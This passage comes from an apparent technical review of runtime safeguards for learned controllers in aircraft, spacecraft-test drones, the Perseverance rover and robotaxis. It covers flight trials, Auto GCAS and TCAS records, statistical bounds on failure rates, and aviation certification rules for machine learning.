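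The flight scenarios included several angles of approach, a moving weather cell, and a new plan partway through to give the safeguard a longer period to assess. In another scenario, Collins used a deliberately defective network. This scenario would reveal the most about the safeguard, but Cofer doesn't report the outcome, the number of encounters, or who could take over. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a separate paper.

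A defect that nobody planted, such as the one that formal analysis found in a Boeing avoidance network, would be an even better test.

### Drones in place of spacecraft

The US Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to test learned controllers for spacecraft without the cost and risk of going into orbit. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which small drones imitated spacecraft inside a cage. The learned controller had to fly one craft around another and inspect 99 points on its surface. A safeguard based on control barrier functions limited the inspecting craft's speed and kept it at least 10 metres from the other. In most of the experiments, a metre in space corresponded to about 1.5 centimetres in the cage.

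The researchers ran nine experiments, all from the same starting position. In six, the controller and the safeguard received the state of a simulated spacecraft, and the drone merely followed the simulated path. The researchers then repeated three of those six with motion-capture cameras that fed the drone's measured position back to the software.

A conventional controller provoked the safeguard by steering straight at the other craft. With simulated data, the safeguard held the simulated craft at 10 metres, but the real drone strayed slightly inside the limit because the safeguard had no information about the real drone's position. With measured data, both the simulated and the real positions crossed the limit, then settled around it instead of continuing to a collision. Once *h* is negative, the barrier condition requires it to rise, so the safeguard pushes the craft back out.

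Only four of the nine experiments combined a learned controller with the safeguard, and only one of those used measured positions. In that experiment, noise made the drone drift towards the wall of the cage, and a second safeguard, which the laboratory uses to protect its drones, had to intervene. It used a model of the drone, while the safeguard under test used a model of a spacecraft.

In one of the runs with simulated data, the safeguard intervened so often to enforce the speed limits that the craft couldn't inspect every point, although it used less fuel.

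Dunlap and colleagues conclude that minor improvements will assure safety "in all scenarios". This is too optimistic, because they ran only nine experiments, all from one starting point. A barrier function with a large enough margin for measurement error would probably have prevented the violations they saw.

### NASA's virtual city

NASA tested a safeguard on many more flights, but the component it guarded was a commercial autopilot, not a learned one. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, treated the autopilot as unverified, as they would have treated a neural network. On 61 flights of small drones between August 2021 and July 2022, the safeguard only recorded the commands it would have given. On 54 more flights up to October 2023, its commands went to the autopilot.

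The safeguard commanded the drone to hover if it came within 50 feet of an obstacle, and to land immediately if the battery had less than 200 seconds left. If the pilot's radio link failed, the drone had to fly to an assigned landing site. When several hazards occurred together, the safeguard acted on the most urgent. The pilot could disconnect the safeguard from the autopilot with a switch.

NASA simulated a city by flying a drone over an empty range and adding virtual buildings and crowds to its map. On one flight, the drone was above a dense crowd and between two buildings when the safeguard commanded it to land immediately. The command followed the safeguard's rules, but landing there might have been a poor choice if the people had been real. The pilot took back control within seconds, and Ancel and colleagues were not trying to test what the autopilot did after receiving a command. The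 flight therefore confirmed that the command reached the autopilot, but not that following it would have been safe.

On another flight, the researchers expected a warning about a virtual building, but the drone's telemetry signal weakened first. This triggered the autopilot's own emergency procedure, and the drone turned towards a landing place until the pilot told it to hover. A simulation of the new safeguard alone could easily have left out the autopilot's older procedure. Ancel and colleagues have since begun to study how to coordinate separate safety systems on the same vehicle.

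Ancel and colleagues entered a constant wind of 8 m/s into the software, which made a loss of control appear likely. They didn't damage any motors or disable the autopilot in flight. The drone had no independent controller to take over if the autopilot stopped working. They acknowledge that virtual hazards gave good verification results but not full validation.

### Fighter aircraft flown by learned agents

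The X-62A is a modified F-16 that software can fly. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that learned controllers, which the Air Force calls AI agents, first flew it in December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, including dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

Safety pilots on board can disengage the agent independently, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The aircraft also has an automatic "safety trip system". An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with letting the team change an agent and fly it again within hours. Such quick changes are the main practical advantage of a safeguard that doesn't depend on the learned component. But a dogfight that needs no intervention is better evidence about the agent than about the safeguard,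 and these accounts don't give the number of times the automatic system acted.

#### A pilot who tried to break the limits

A more direct test of a safeguard took place on the same aircraft in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot took the place of the learned agent and tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and *g*-force. The pilot could also override the safeguard.

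The safeguard, called Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with that of a fallback, which is a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command.

To find λ, the computer simulates the fallback turn from the aircraft's current state and measures how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit. λ is near 0 when there is plenty of room and reaches 1 when there is none. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards forbidden airspace, and the fallback commands 20 degrees per second away from it. The aircraft then receives a command of 25 degrees per second towards the airspace at λ = 0.25, and 5 degrees per second away from it at λ = 0.75.

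In one test, the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. Near the limits it bobbed gently up and down as λ fluctuated. The guardrails also started to act fairly far above the floor, which Singletary and colleagues consider too cautious.

The *g*-force limit was less successful. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails never commanded more than 4 *g*, but the aircraft briefly went slightly over. In the safeguard's model, the aircraft approaches the commanded value smoothly, without overshooting, but the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model, either of which might fix the problem. They also write that Guardrails satisfied the safety limits in all tests, which is a slight overstatement given these overshoots.

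A hostile pilot is a good but imperfect substitute for a bad network, because a network can change its commands many times a second, in patterns no human could produce.

#### Later flights

In April 2026 an agent flew the X-62A using live data from an infrared sensor that tracked a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not how many were attempted or how often the safety pilot intervened. The latest statement from the Air Force Test Pilot School, in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, mentions a parallel programme that tested "enhanced safety rules" for keeping the aircraft within limits its users set, but doesn't list the rules or give results. The Air Force has also begun piloted flights and autonomy tests of other modified F-16s (Stassis, *Air Force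 begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, 2026).

#### An aircraft with nobody on board

Learned agents also flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, in July 2023. Its safeguards clipped the agent's commands to fixed ranges and disabled the agent if the aircraft exceeded limits on speed or altitude. A remote pilot could also disable it at any time. Before the flight, a test team examined these safeguards on the assumption that the agent "could do anything at any time". Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, report three weaknesses:

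- The aircraft clipped each command separately, so an agent could still send an unsafe combination of permitted commands, or a series of them that made the aircraft swing more and more widely.
- The team couldn't easily change the speed and altitude limits. To test the automatic cut-off, they would have had to fly the aircraft up to its real limits.
- The remote pilot's display had no direct indication of the agent's status. "Autonomy mode" could be on when the agent wasn't in control.

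The last weakness is particularly worrying because many trials rely on a person as the final safeguard. The design was already fixed when the team did the analysis, so they had to use what Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids". Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design.

### How much a successful trial proves

None of these trials is large enough to establish a low failure rate. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the failure rates for four of them, under the generous assumptions that all runs succeeded and were independent.

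| Trial | Runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| NASA flights with the safeguard connected | 54 | 5.4% |
| X-62A intercepts | 27 | 10.5% |
| X-62A flights by agents, 2022–2023 | 21 | 13% |
| Guardrails test points | 14 | 19% |

Even the best of these bounds allows about one failure in 18 flights. NASA took about 15 months to fly its 54 flights. At that pace, it would need roughly 70 years to fly the 3,000 that could support a claim of one failure in a thousand. The bounds also apply only to the conditions of the trials, where the hazards were often virtual and a person could end the run early.

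Engineers can reasonably reply that they fly these trials to check the assumptions behind the theorems, not to measure a failure rate. These assumptions include an accurate model of the vehicle, known limits on sensor error and a safeguard that acts on time. A few runs can be enough, because a wrong assumption often causes trouble in nearly every run. If a modelling error shows up in 90% of runs, the chance of missing it in three independent runs is one in a thousand. The *g*-force overshoots and the drone's drift towards the wall both appeared within a handful of flights.

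This reply works much less well for assumptions that fail rarely. If a problem arises on one flight in a thousand, there is about a 95% chance that it won't appear in 54 flights. A braking test on dry ground can't reveal that the ground is loose somewhere else. Engineers have to suspect such problems before they can look for them.

Engineers can test the safeguard harder on each flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out a test plan for a neural network that flies as wingman to another aircraft. Some of the planned tests replace the network with a scripted controller, so that engineers can choose when to challenge the safeguard. The lead aircraft can be virtual, which removes the risk of a collision, and a safety pilot monitors the real aircraft.

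However, a virtual lead aircraft doesn't test whether the sensors can find a real one. The trials closest to real use combine a learned component, real sensors and a deliberate fault. Boeing's trial of a taxiing aircraft with an obscured camera did this, and the flights with Collins's defective network seem to have done so too. These are among the trials that DARPA and Cofer describe in the least detail.

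## The record of safeguards in service

Safeguards in everyday service face real emergencies, over far more hours than any trial can cover. However, the safeguards with the longest records protect human pilots, and a pilot who blacks out fails differently from a neural network that misreads an image. Vehicles with learned components have shorter records that are harder to interpret.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

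The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force wanted the system because pilots were flying working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Some of these pilots were disoriented or concentrating on a target, and others had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

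Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who blacked out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 *g*. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He couldn't respond to the recorded cockpit voice calling "altitude" and then "pull up", or to his instructor, who told him three times by radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

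Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, sets out the steps that ground collision avoidance systems of this kind follow:

1. The system measures the aircraft's own motion.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would take in an escape manoeuvre. For the F-16, this is a roll to wings-level and a 5 *g* pull.
3. It scans a stored terrain map and reduces the ground ahead to a simple profile, with an allowance for errors.
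4. It compares the escape path with the profile and works out how much time remains before the escape must begin.
5. When the time runs out, it flies the escape and notifies the pilot.

This is the Simplex design with a person in place of the learned controller and a monitor that simulates the fallback during operation.

### Acting at the last moment

Auto GCAS intervenes very late. Its designers intended it to act when the aircraft was within 1.5 seconds of the point of no return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 1,000 feet in that time.

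Automatic recovery systems act late to avoid interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose. Older systems only warned the pilot, so they had to leave the pilot time to react. If a pilot needs two seconds to react and the aircraft is diving at 500 feet per second, the warning must come 1,000 feet higher than an automatic recovery would. Many such warnings are unnecessary because the pilot was about to pull up anyway. An automatic system can wait until almost no competent pilot would still be diving.

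The engineers put doing no harm first, and *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because a pilot who can't trust the system may switch it off and lose its protection. Test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on its freedom from nuisance interventions and on whether its manoeuvre resembled what they would have done.

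Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that a 2010 project carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers later adjusted the predicted paths, the recoveries and the height margins to protect more of the flight and interfere less. This tuning doesn't automatically transfer to other aircraft. A version under test for light aircraft protected them well but intervened unnecessarily on more than 30% of flights, especially near airports.

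### Counting the aircraft saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither source dates its count, so the laboratory's lower figures may be older.

The figure of 12 F-16s saved has also stayed the same since at least spring 2022, most likely because nobody has updated it. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gave it then, along with three F-22s. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division still spoke of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Twelve saves in the first seven and a half years is one every seven or eight months. At that rate,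 about seven more would have followed by the end of 2026, and the chance of none would be below one in a thousand.

People also disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents, but Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. In that incident, in June 2020, a pilot in cloud was looking at a display while his aircraft rolled almost upside down and dived at about 600 mph. The system pulled it out about 2,600 feet above the ground. In a 2016 incident over the Gulf of Mexico, the system only sounded a warning, and the pilot himself recovered the aircraft at 1,430 feet above the sea. The Safety Center counted it because he had not noticed his descent and, without the warning, would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water.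 This judgement is reasonable, but it depends on what the pilot would have done otherwise.

Even if the count of saves were undisputed, the Air Force could not calculate a success rate without also counting the occasions when the system should have acted and didn't. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents, but 12 saves are too few to confirm that. If the system had faced exactly 12 emergencies and succeeded in all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be about 22%. The saves do show that the safeguard works when the primary controller has really failed, which the trials in the previous section mostly couldn't show.

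Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea. Taiwan had ordered Auto GCAS but had not yet installed it, because its older aircraft have analogue flight controls that engineers first had to adapt. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the missing system. He explained that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it couldn't have acted if that computer had failed. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula for a monitored aircraft, this risk belongs in the term *M*, which covers failures in anything that the monitor and the working channel share.

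More evidence should come as more aircraft carry the system. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Collision warnings for airliners

Airliners have carried a safeguard against mid-air collisions since the 1990s. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend, but leaves the controls to them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS chooses an instruction.

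TCAS calculates how soon and how closely two aircraft will pass if both keep their present speed and direction. If they would pass too close together, it projects a climb and a descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It issues the mildest instruction in that direction that achieves the required separation. In one example, an order to stop climbing would leave less than the required 400 feet of separation, so TCAS orders a descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

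If both aircraft have TCAS, they must not both descend. The aircraft with the lower radio address chooses first and sends the other a message that limits its choice, such as "Do Not Climb".

Jet airliners flew about eight times as many hours in 2025 as in 1970, but their rate of mid-air collisions fell by a factor of nearly 100 over that period, to about one per 650 million flight hours. At the current 75 million hours a year, that is about one collision every nine years. The rate is still slightly above one per billion hours, the limit designers often set for a single catastrophic failure. The world's entire jet fleet had to fly for decades before a rate this low could be measured.

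The improvement was not due to TCAS alone. Some of it came before TCAS, and radar, transponders, air traffic control and pilot training also got better over the same years. In the United States, small private aircraft, few of which have collision avoidance equipment, collide about 160 times as often per hour. But their pilots also rely more on seeing each other and spend more time in crowded airspace near airports, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of TCAS either.

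Simulation can isolate a safeguard's effect. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that the collision avoidance system TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions. Equipping the second aircraft therefore cuts the remaining risk by a factor of nearly 8. These estimates depend on a model of how aircraft encounter one another, which researchers built from radar records.

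#### Two collisions

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the one from TCAS. TCAS had calculated its advice on the assumption that the pilots would obey it, and its fixed logic worked poorly when they did not. Today's procedures give TCAS priority over the controller, and a controller who learns that a crew is following TCAS must stop giving that aircraft instructions to separate it from others. A vehicle with two safeguards needs a similar rule for which one takes priority, as the earlier NASA drone flights also showed when the autopilot's own emergency procedure took over.

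In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, ending nine years without a mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere. Katz and colleagues say TCAS performed as intended in this accident, and they argue that helicopters need their own collision avoidance system.

#### The successor to TCAS

TCAS also raises many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. Engineers find this hard to correct because the system's logic consists of many hand-written rules, and changing one can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

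Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table of scores instead. The neural networks for ACAS Xu discussed earlier compress such a table. A computer calculates the table from a model in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot may be slow to respond. The calculation assigns a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction. It then works backwards from the moment of collision to find the action with the best expected result in each situation.

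When another aircraft is at nearly the same height but still some way off, the best action is often to wait until it is clear whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. When a collision is only moments away, the table may recommend nothing, because the aircraft has already left the recoverable set and neither a climb nor a descent would prevent the collision.

Nobody wrote the entries in ACAS X's table by hand, so the system is closer to a learned component than TCAS is. But its designers wrote down the model and the penalties, and other engineers can inspect them, unlike what a neural network has learned from its training images.

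The designers still needed real flights to find some problems. They flew 279 scripted encounters, which exposed several performance issues, and then nine months of ordinary flights across the United States, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and tracking. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a record every time they order a manoeuvre. Researchers and regulators can use these records to study how often the systems intervene and whether each intervention was needed, which the published counts of Auto GCAS saves don't allow.

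### Replacing the pilot with a network

Hobbs and colleagues present Auto GCAS as a model for guarding learned controllers because its monitor works the same way whatever caused the dive. The same pull-up can save an aircraft heading for a hill whether the pilot is unconscious or a network is faulty. Skoog describes how NASA extended the idea to drones with untrusted controllers, using separate monitors for terrain, obstacles and no-fly zones. When the monitors' outputs conflict, the software gives priority to the hazard with the worst consequences. A drone that hits the ground damages only property, while one that hits another aircraft could kill people, so the priorities differ from those for a fighter with a pilot on board.

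The F-16 fleet's low number of emergencies can't be assumed for a system controlled by a neural network. Suppose a safeguard fails in 2% of emergencies. If a fleet has 12 emergencies in seven and a half years, as the F-16 count suggests, the safeguard will fail about once in 30 years. If a network causes one emergency a day, the safeguard will fail about once every 50 days. Frequent interventions are a realistic worry, because Musau and colleagues' racing-car safeguard had to reject most of the network's commands at high speed. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

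The situation after the rescue is also different. The student over Arizona woke up and could fly the aircraft again, but a network that dived because it misread the terrain may make the same error as soon as it regains control. The safeguard therefore needs a separate rule for when to hand control back.

Auto GCAS also has a fairly easy perception problem. It needs the aircraft's own motion and a map of the ground, which stays fixed. A car has to detect pedestrians and other cars, usually with learned components, so the success of Auto GCAS is weak evidence that a similar safeguard would work on the road.

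A learned component is easier to guard than a pilot in one respect. A pilot may switch off a safeguard out of annoyance, which a network won't do, and engineers can leave out the override that F-16 pilots have. The safeguard can therefore act earlier and keep a larger margin, though this interferes somewhat with the mission.

### Checking a route before the rover drives

Engineers can sometimes check a learned component's plan before the vehicle moves. Mars is on average 140 million miles from Earth, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts the signal delay at about 20 minutes, too long for anyone to steer a rover live. For 28 years, human drivers have therefore planned each route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the whole plan to the rover.

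In December 2025, an AI model planned the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover, according to NASA. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, used Anthropic's Claude models. The AI used orbital photographs and terrain slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and to produce a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

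Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA says they did this to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, which is narrower than proving that the route was safe. The AI also didn't control the wheels directly. NASA's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several possible paths over a height map as it drove.

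NASA's account doesn't mention the checks catching any mistake in the AI's plan, and two successful drives are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The drives therefore show that the procedure can work, but give little evidence of how it would handle a bad plan.

The procedure has a large advantage over a safeguard in a car, because engineers can examine a plan for much longer than the fraction of a second that a car's monitor has. However, they can only check the plan against what they know about the ground, so it can pass and still lead the rover into sand looser than they assumed.

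### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxis use learned components in ordinary traffic, among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Researchers judge the safety of robotaxis mainly by comparing their crash rate per mile with that of human drivers.

Strong evidence that a fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers doesn't establish that it has fewer fatal ones. Suppose a fleet has 20 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have 100. The best estimate is that the fleet has 80% fewer. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 88% fewer, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce the difference. If the same fleet has 2 fatal crashes where human drivers would be expected to have 4, the interval runs from 94% fewer to 81% more, so the fleet could be either much safer or much more dangerous.

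These intervals account only for chance. The comparison can also be wrong if the human drivers drove on different roads or at different times, or if they reported a smaller share of their minor crashes. Operators also update their software, so the miles may come from several versions of the system.

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would be statistical evidence, not a guarantee, because an average can hide a rare situation in which the car always fails. The crash rate also measures the whole operation, including the learned components, the safeguards and any human help, so a low rate can't show whether the safeguard prevented many crashes or never had to act. Individual failures often reveal more about that.

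### Three failures on the road

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had suppressed automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the safety driver, who did not brake in time. Like Uber, the designers of Auto GCAS had to avoid unnecessary interventions, which are a nuisance and can be dangerous. They improved their predictions until the system could wait until the last moment to act. Disabling a safeguard also prevents unnecessary interventions, but it removes the protection and any proven guarantee that depends on it, and it leaves a person to notice within seconds a danger that the software has missed or won't act on.

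A safeguard can also make things worse by acting. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her as well. It then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath it.

The only safe action after this collision was to stay still, but the car pulled over, which is usually a sensible fallback because it gets the car out of traffic. The theorems assume that a safe fallback exists, and one did here, but the car used another. Selecting the right one required information that a person was underneath the car, which a description of the road ahead doesn't include. Engineers could reduce this risk by making the car stay where it is after any contact with a person until somebody has checked. The car would then block traffic more often, which is a much smaller harm.

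In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets. Stopping may be cautious for a single car that is unsure what to do at a junction with no working traffic lights, but many cars stopping at once can block the streets, including for emergency services.

Testing one car won't reveal this problem. In a fleet of 500 cars, each car might stop for ten minutes in every 1,000 hours of driving. On average, fewer than one car would be stopped at any moment, and if the stops were independent, a small team could deal with them all. But a power cut can make every car near a dark junction stop at the same time, so the average doesn't predict how many will need help. Before relying on stopping as a fallback, operators need to work out what happens if a large part of the fleet stops together, and how quickly they could get it moving again.

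## Assurance cases and certification rules

A neural network needs an aviation authority's approval before it can steer an aircraft with passengers on board. No proof, test or trial is enough on its own, so developers combine them in an assurance case. They also have to satisfy rules that authorities designed for software written line by line by people.

### Why the software rules don't fit

Under DO-178C, aircraft software must do what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers show this partly through traceability. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) explain in *Final Report AFE 87* that existing processes need explicitly specified behaviour that engineers can trace down to the source code. In a hand-written program that finds the painted line on a runway, an engineer can point to the lines of code that serve each requirement. Structural coverage is a cross-check. The tests come from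 the requirements, so code that no test reaches suggests either a missing requirement or an unintended function.

Neither check works for a trained network. Cofer points out that its layers, neurons and weights, and the individual lines of code that run it, don't represent design choices that can be traced to a requirement. A single image can exercise all the code, so there is no untested code that could reveal missing data or unintended behaviour. Anything the network failed to learn about afternoons is spread through weights that every test uses.

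How much a neural network's lack of traceability matters depends on what happens if the software fails. Aviation engineers assign each item a level based on how severe the effects of a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). Cofer suggests that at level D developers could treat a network as a black box and test it against its requirements, perhaps with a description of its data, operating domain and basic architecture. At higher levels they need a substitute for traceability.

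### Assuring the learning process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that help people make decisions, as Aviation Today (2021) reported. Its substitute is *learning assurance*, which EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes as adapting the principles of development assurance to systems that learn. Developers must control the data and the training as carefully as they used to control the code. Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard on similar lines through their committees G-34 and WG-114. Cofer outlines its process:

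1. Developers define the operating domain from the system's requirements. They collect data that are complete and representative for that domain, and train the network to a performance target.
2. They verify the trained network's generalisation, stability and robustness.
3. They implement the network on the aircraft's hardware by traditional methods.
4. They check that the implemented version keeps the properties of the trained one.

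Data are complete if they include every part of the operating domain, and representative if the conditions appear in the right proportions. These aims can conflict. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, the aircraft left the runway less often after training on images spread evenly over the test conditions than after training on images drawn at random from those conditions.

Whether data are complete also depends on where developers draw the boundary of the domain. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) examines a training set for a taxiing aircraft, made by driving down the runway from various starting positions. The set covered normal taxiing but not an aircraft that enters the runway halfway along. The designers had to decide whether this case was a gap in the data or outside the domain.

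Cofer defines the three properties in the second step by where the input lies. Generalisation concerns inputs inside the domain that fall between the training examples, such as an image taken at 10:30 when the training images were taken at 10:00 and 11:00. Stability concerns small disturbances, such as a speck of dirt that might change the network's estimate by several metres. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the domain, such as the heaviest rain in which the developers promised the system would work.

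Verifiers can prove that a network is stable under small pixel changes, but generalisation is harder to prove. One EASA objective that He and Schumann list is that applicants should provide "quantifiable generalization guarantees". For a camera network, such a guarantee is a statistical bound that holds only if the test data match the conditions in use. Werner (2026) adds in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. Applicants therefore don't know which demonstrations EASA will accept.

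EASA recognizes that learning assurance can fall short. Under another of its objectives, applicants decide whether their evidence is sufficient or they need to reduce the remaining risk by other means. To reduce that risk, He and Schumann use a safeguard.

### Bounding the component instead

Engineers can also certify what surrounds the network instead of assuring the network itself. The standards organisation ASTM published the standard for this, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It puts the Simplex design into a form that an applicant can present to an authority. He and Schumann explain that the standard treats the learned component's outputs as untrustworthy even when its inputs are sound, and that the monitor is conventional software with its own certification.

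Engineers don't need to trace the network's weights to requirements, but the monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the standard that the network could not. If leaving the runway would be hazardous, the braking logic and the system that measures the aircraft's position must meet the standard for components whose failure would be hazardous.

Redman and colleagues concluded that such monitors could keep a system adequately safe if they detect and intercept bad outputs quickly enough. Their project included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The conclusion is a useful sign of industry opinion, but it isn't regulatory approval.

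He and Schumann also tried to reduce how often the fallback has to take over. They used two networks for the same taxiing task. One was slightly biased on one side of the centreline, while the other was better there but made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. Their monitor can switch to whichever network suits the situation, and uses the fallback only if neither is suitable. But the monitor relies on a map of each network's strengths, derived from simulation, which gives engineers more to verify.

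EASA (2026) accepts similar reasoning for AI tools that aviation organisations use, which may not need qualification if their users fully and independently verify the outputs. A monitor on an aircraft usually checks only that a command isn't dangerous, which is less than verifying that it is correct.

### The rules in late 2026

Most of the documents for learned components are still drafts or guidance. The table shows their status in late 2026, with dates for the European drafts from EASA and EUROCAE's WG-114.

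| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with people | Published March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds guidance on reinforcement learning and advanced automation | Published for comment 3 June 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules on trustworthy AI | Published 10 November 2025, not yet adopted |
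| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Learning assurance | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| ASTM F3269 | Safeguards around complex functions | Published 2017, revised 2021 |
| FAA Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance | The FAA's plans and principles | First version published 2024 |

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target date. SAE's first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The first issue will cover only networks that stop learning before use and are trained by supervised learning, in which developers supply the right answer for each example. It will not cover Boeing's avoidance network, which was trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

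Developers also can't use the draft for any item above level C. This is stricter than Cofer's view that networks with a few numerical inputs could eventually reach level A. A safeguard may help because aviation practice can allow a lower level for one part when an independent part protects against its failures.

A network can meet an accuracy threshold and still make all its errors in a row at a runway crossing. The presentation's statement equating safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds is therefore too simple.

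EASA's proposed rules are also cautious. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says it will at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and that safety-related systems may not keep learning in operation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will apply it to particular areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded as of September. An aircraft that flies with little or no human intervention comes under "advanced automation", a level in EASA's 2023 roadmap. The agency's only technical guidance for that level so far is in a proposed concept paper (EASA, 2026), which was open for comment until 12 August.

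The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. A certified safeguard addresses part of this objection, since investigators could examine the component that overrides the learned one, but it doesn't meet the demand that a person make the decisions.

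EASA can write special conditions for individual projects, so these can move faster than the general rules. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that early in 2026 the agency might certify an AI system for detecting other aircraft, with continuous safety assessment in service.

The FAA's roadmap is a plan and contains no requirements for applicants to meet. It distinguishes between systems that have finished learning and systems that continue to learn, much as the European drafts do. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to work on harmonising their approval of advanced technologies.

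### A worked argument for a flight controller

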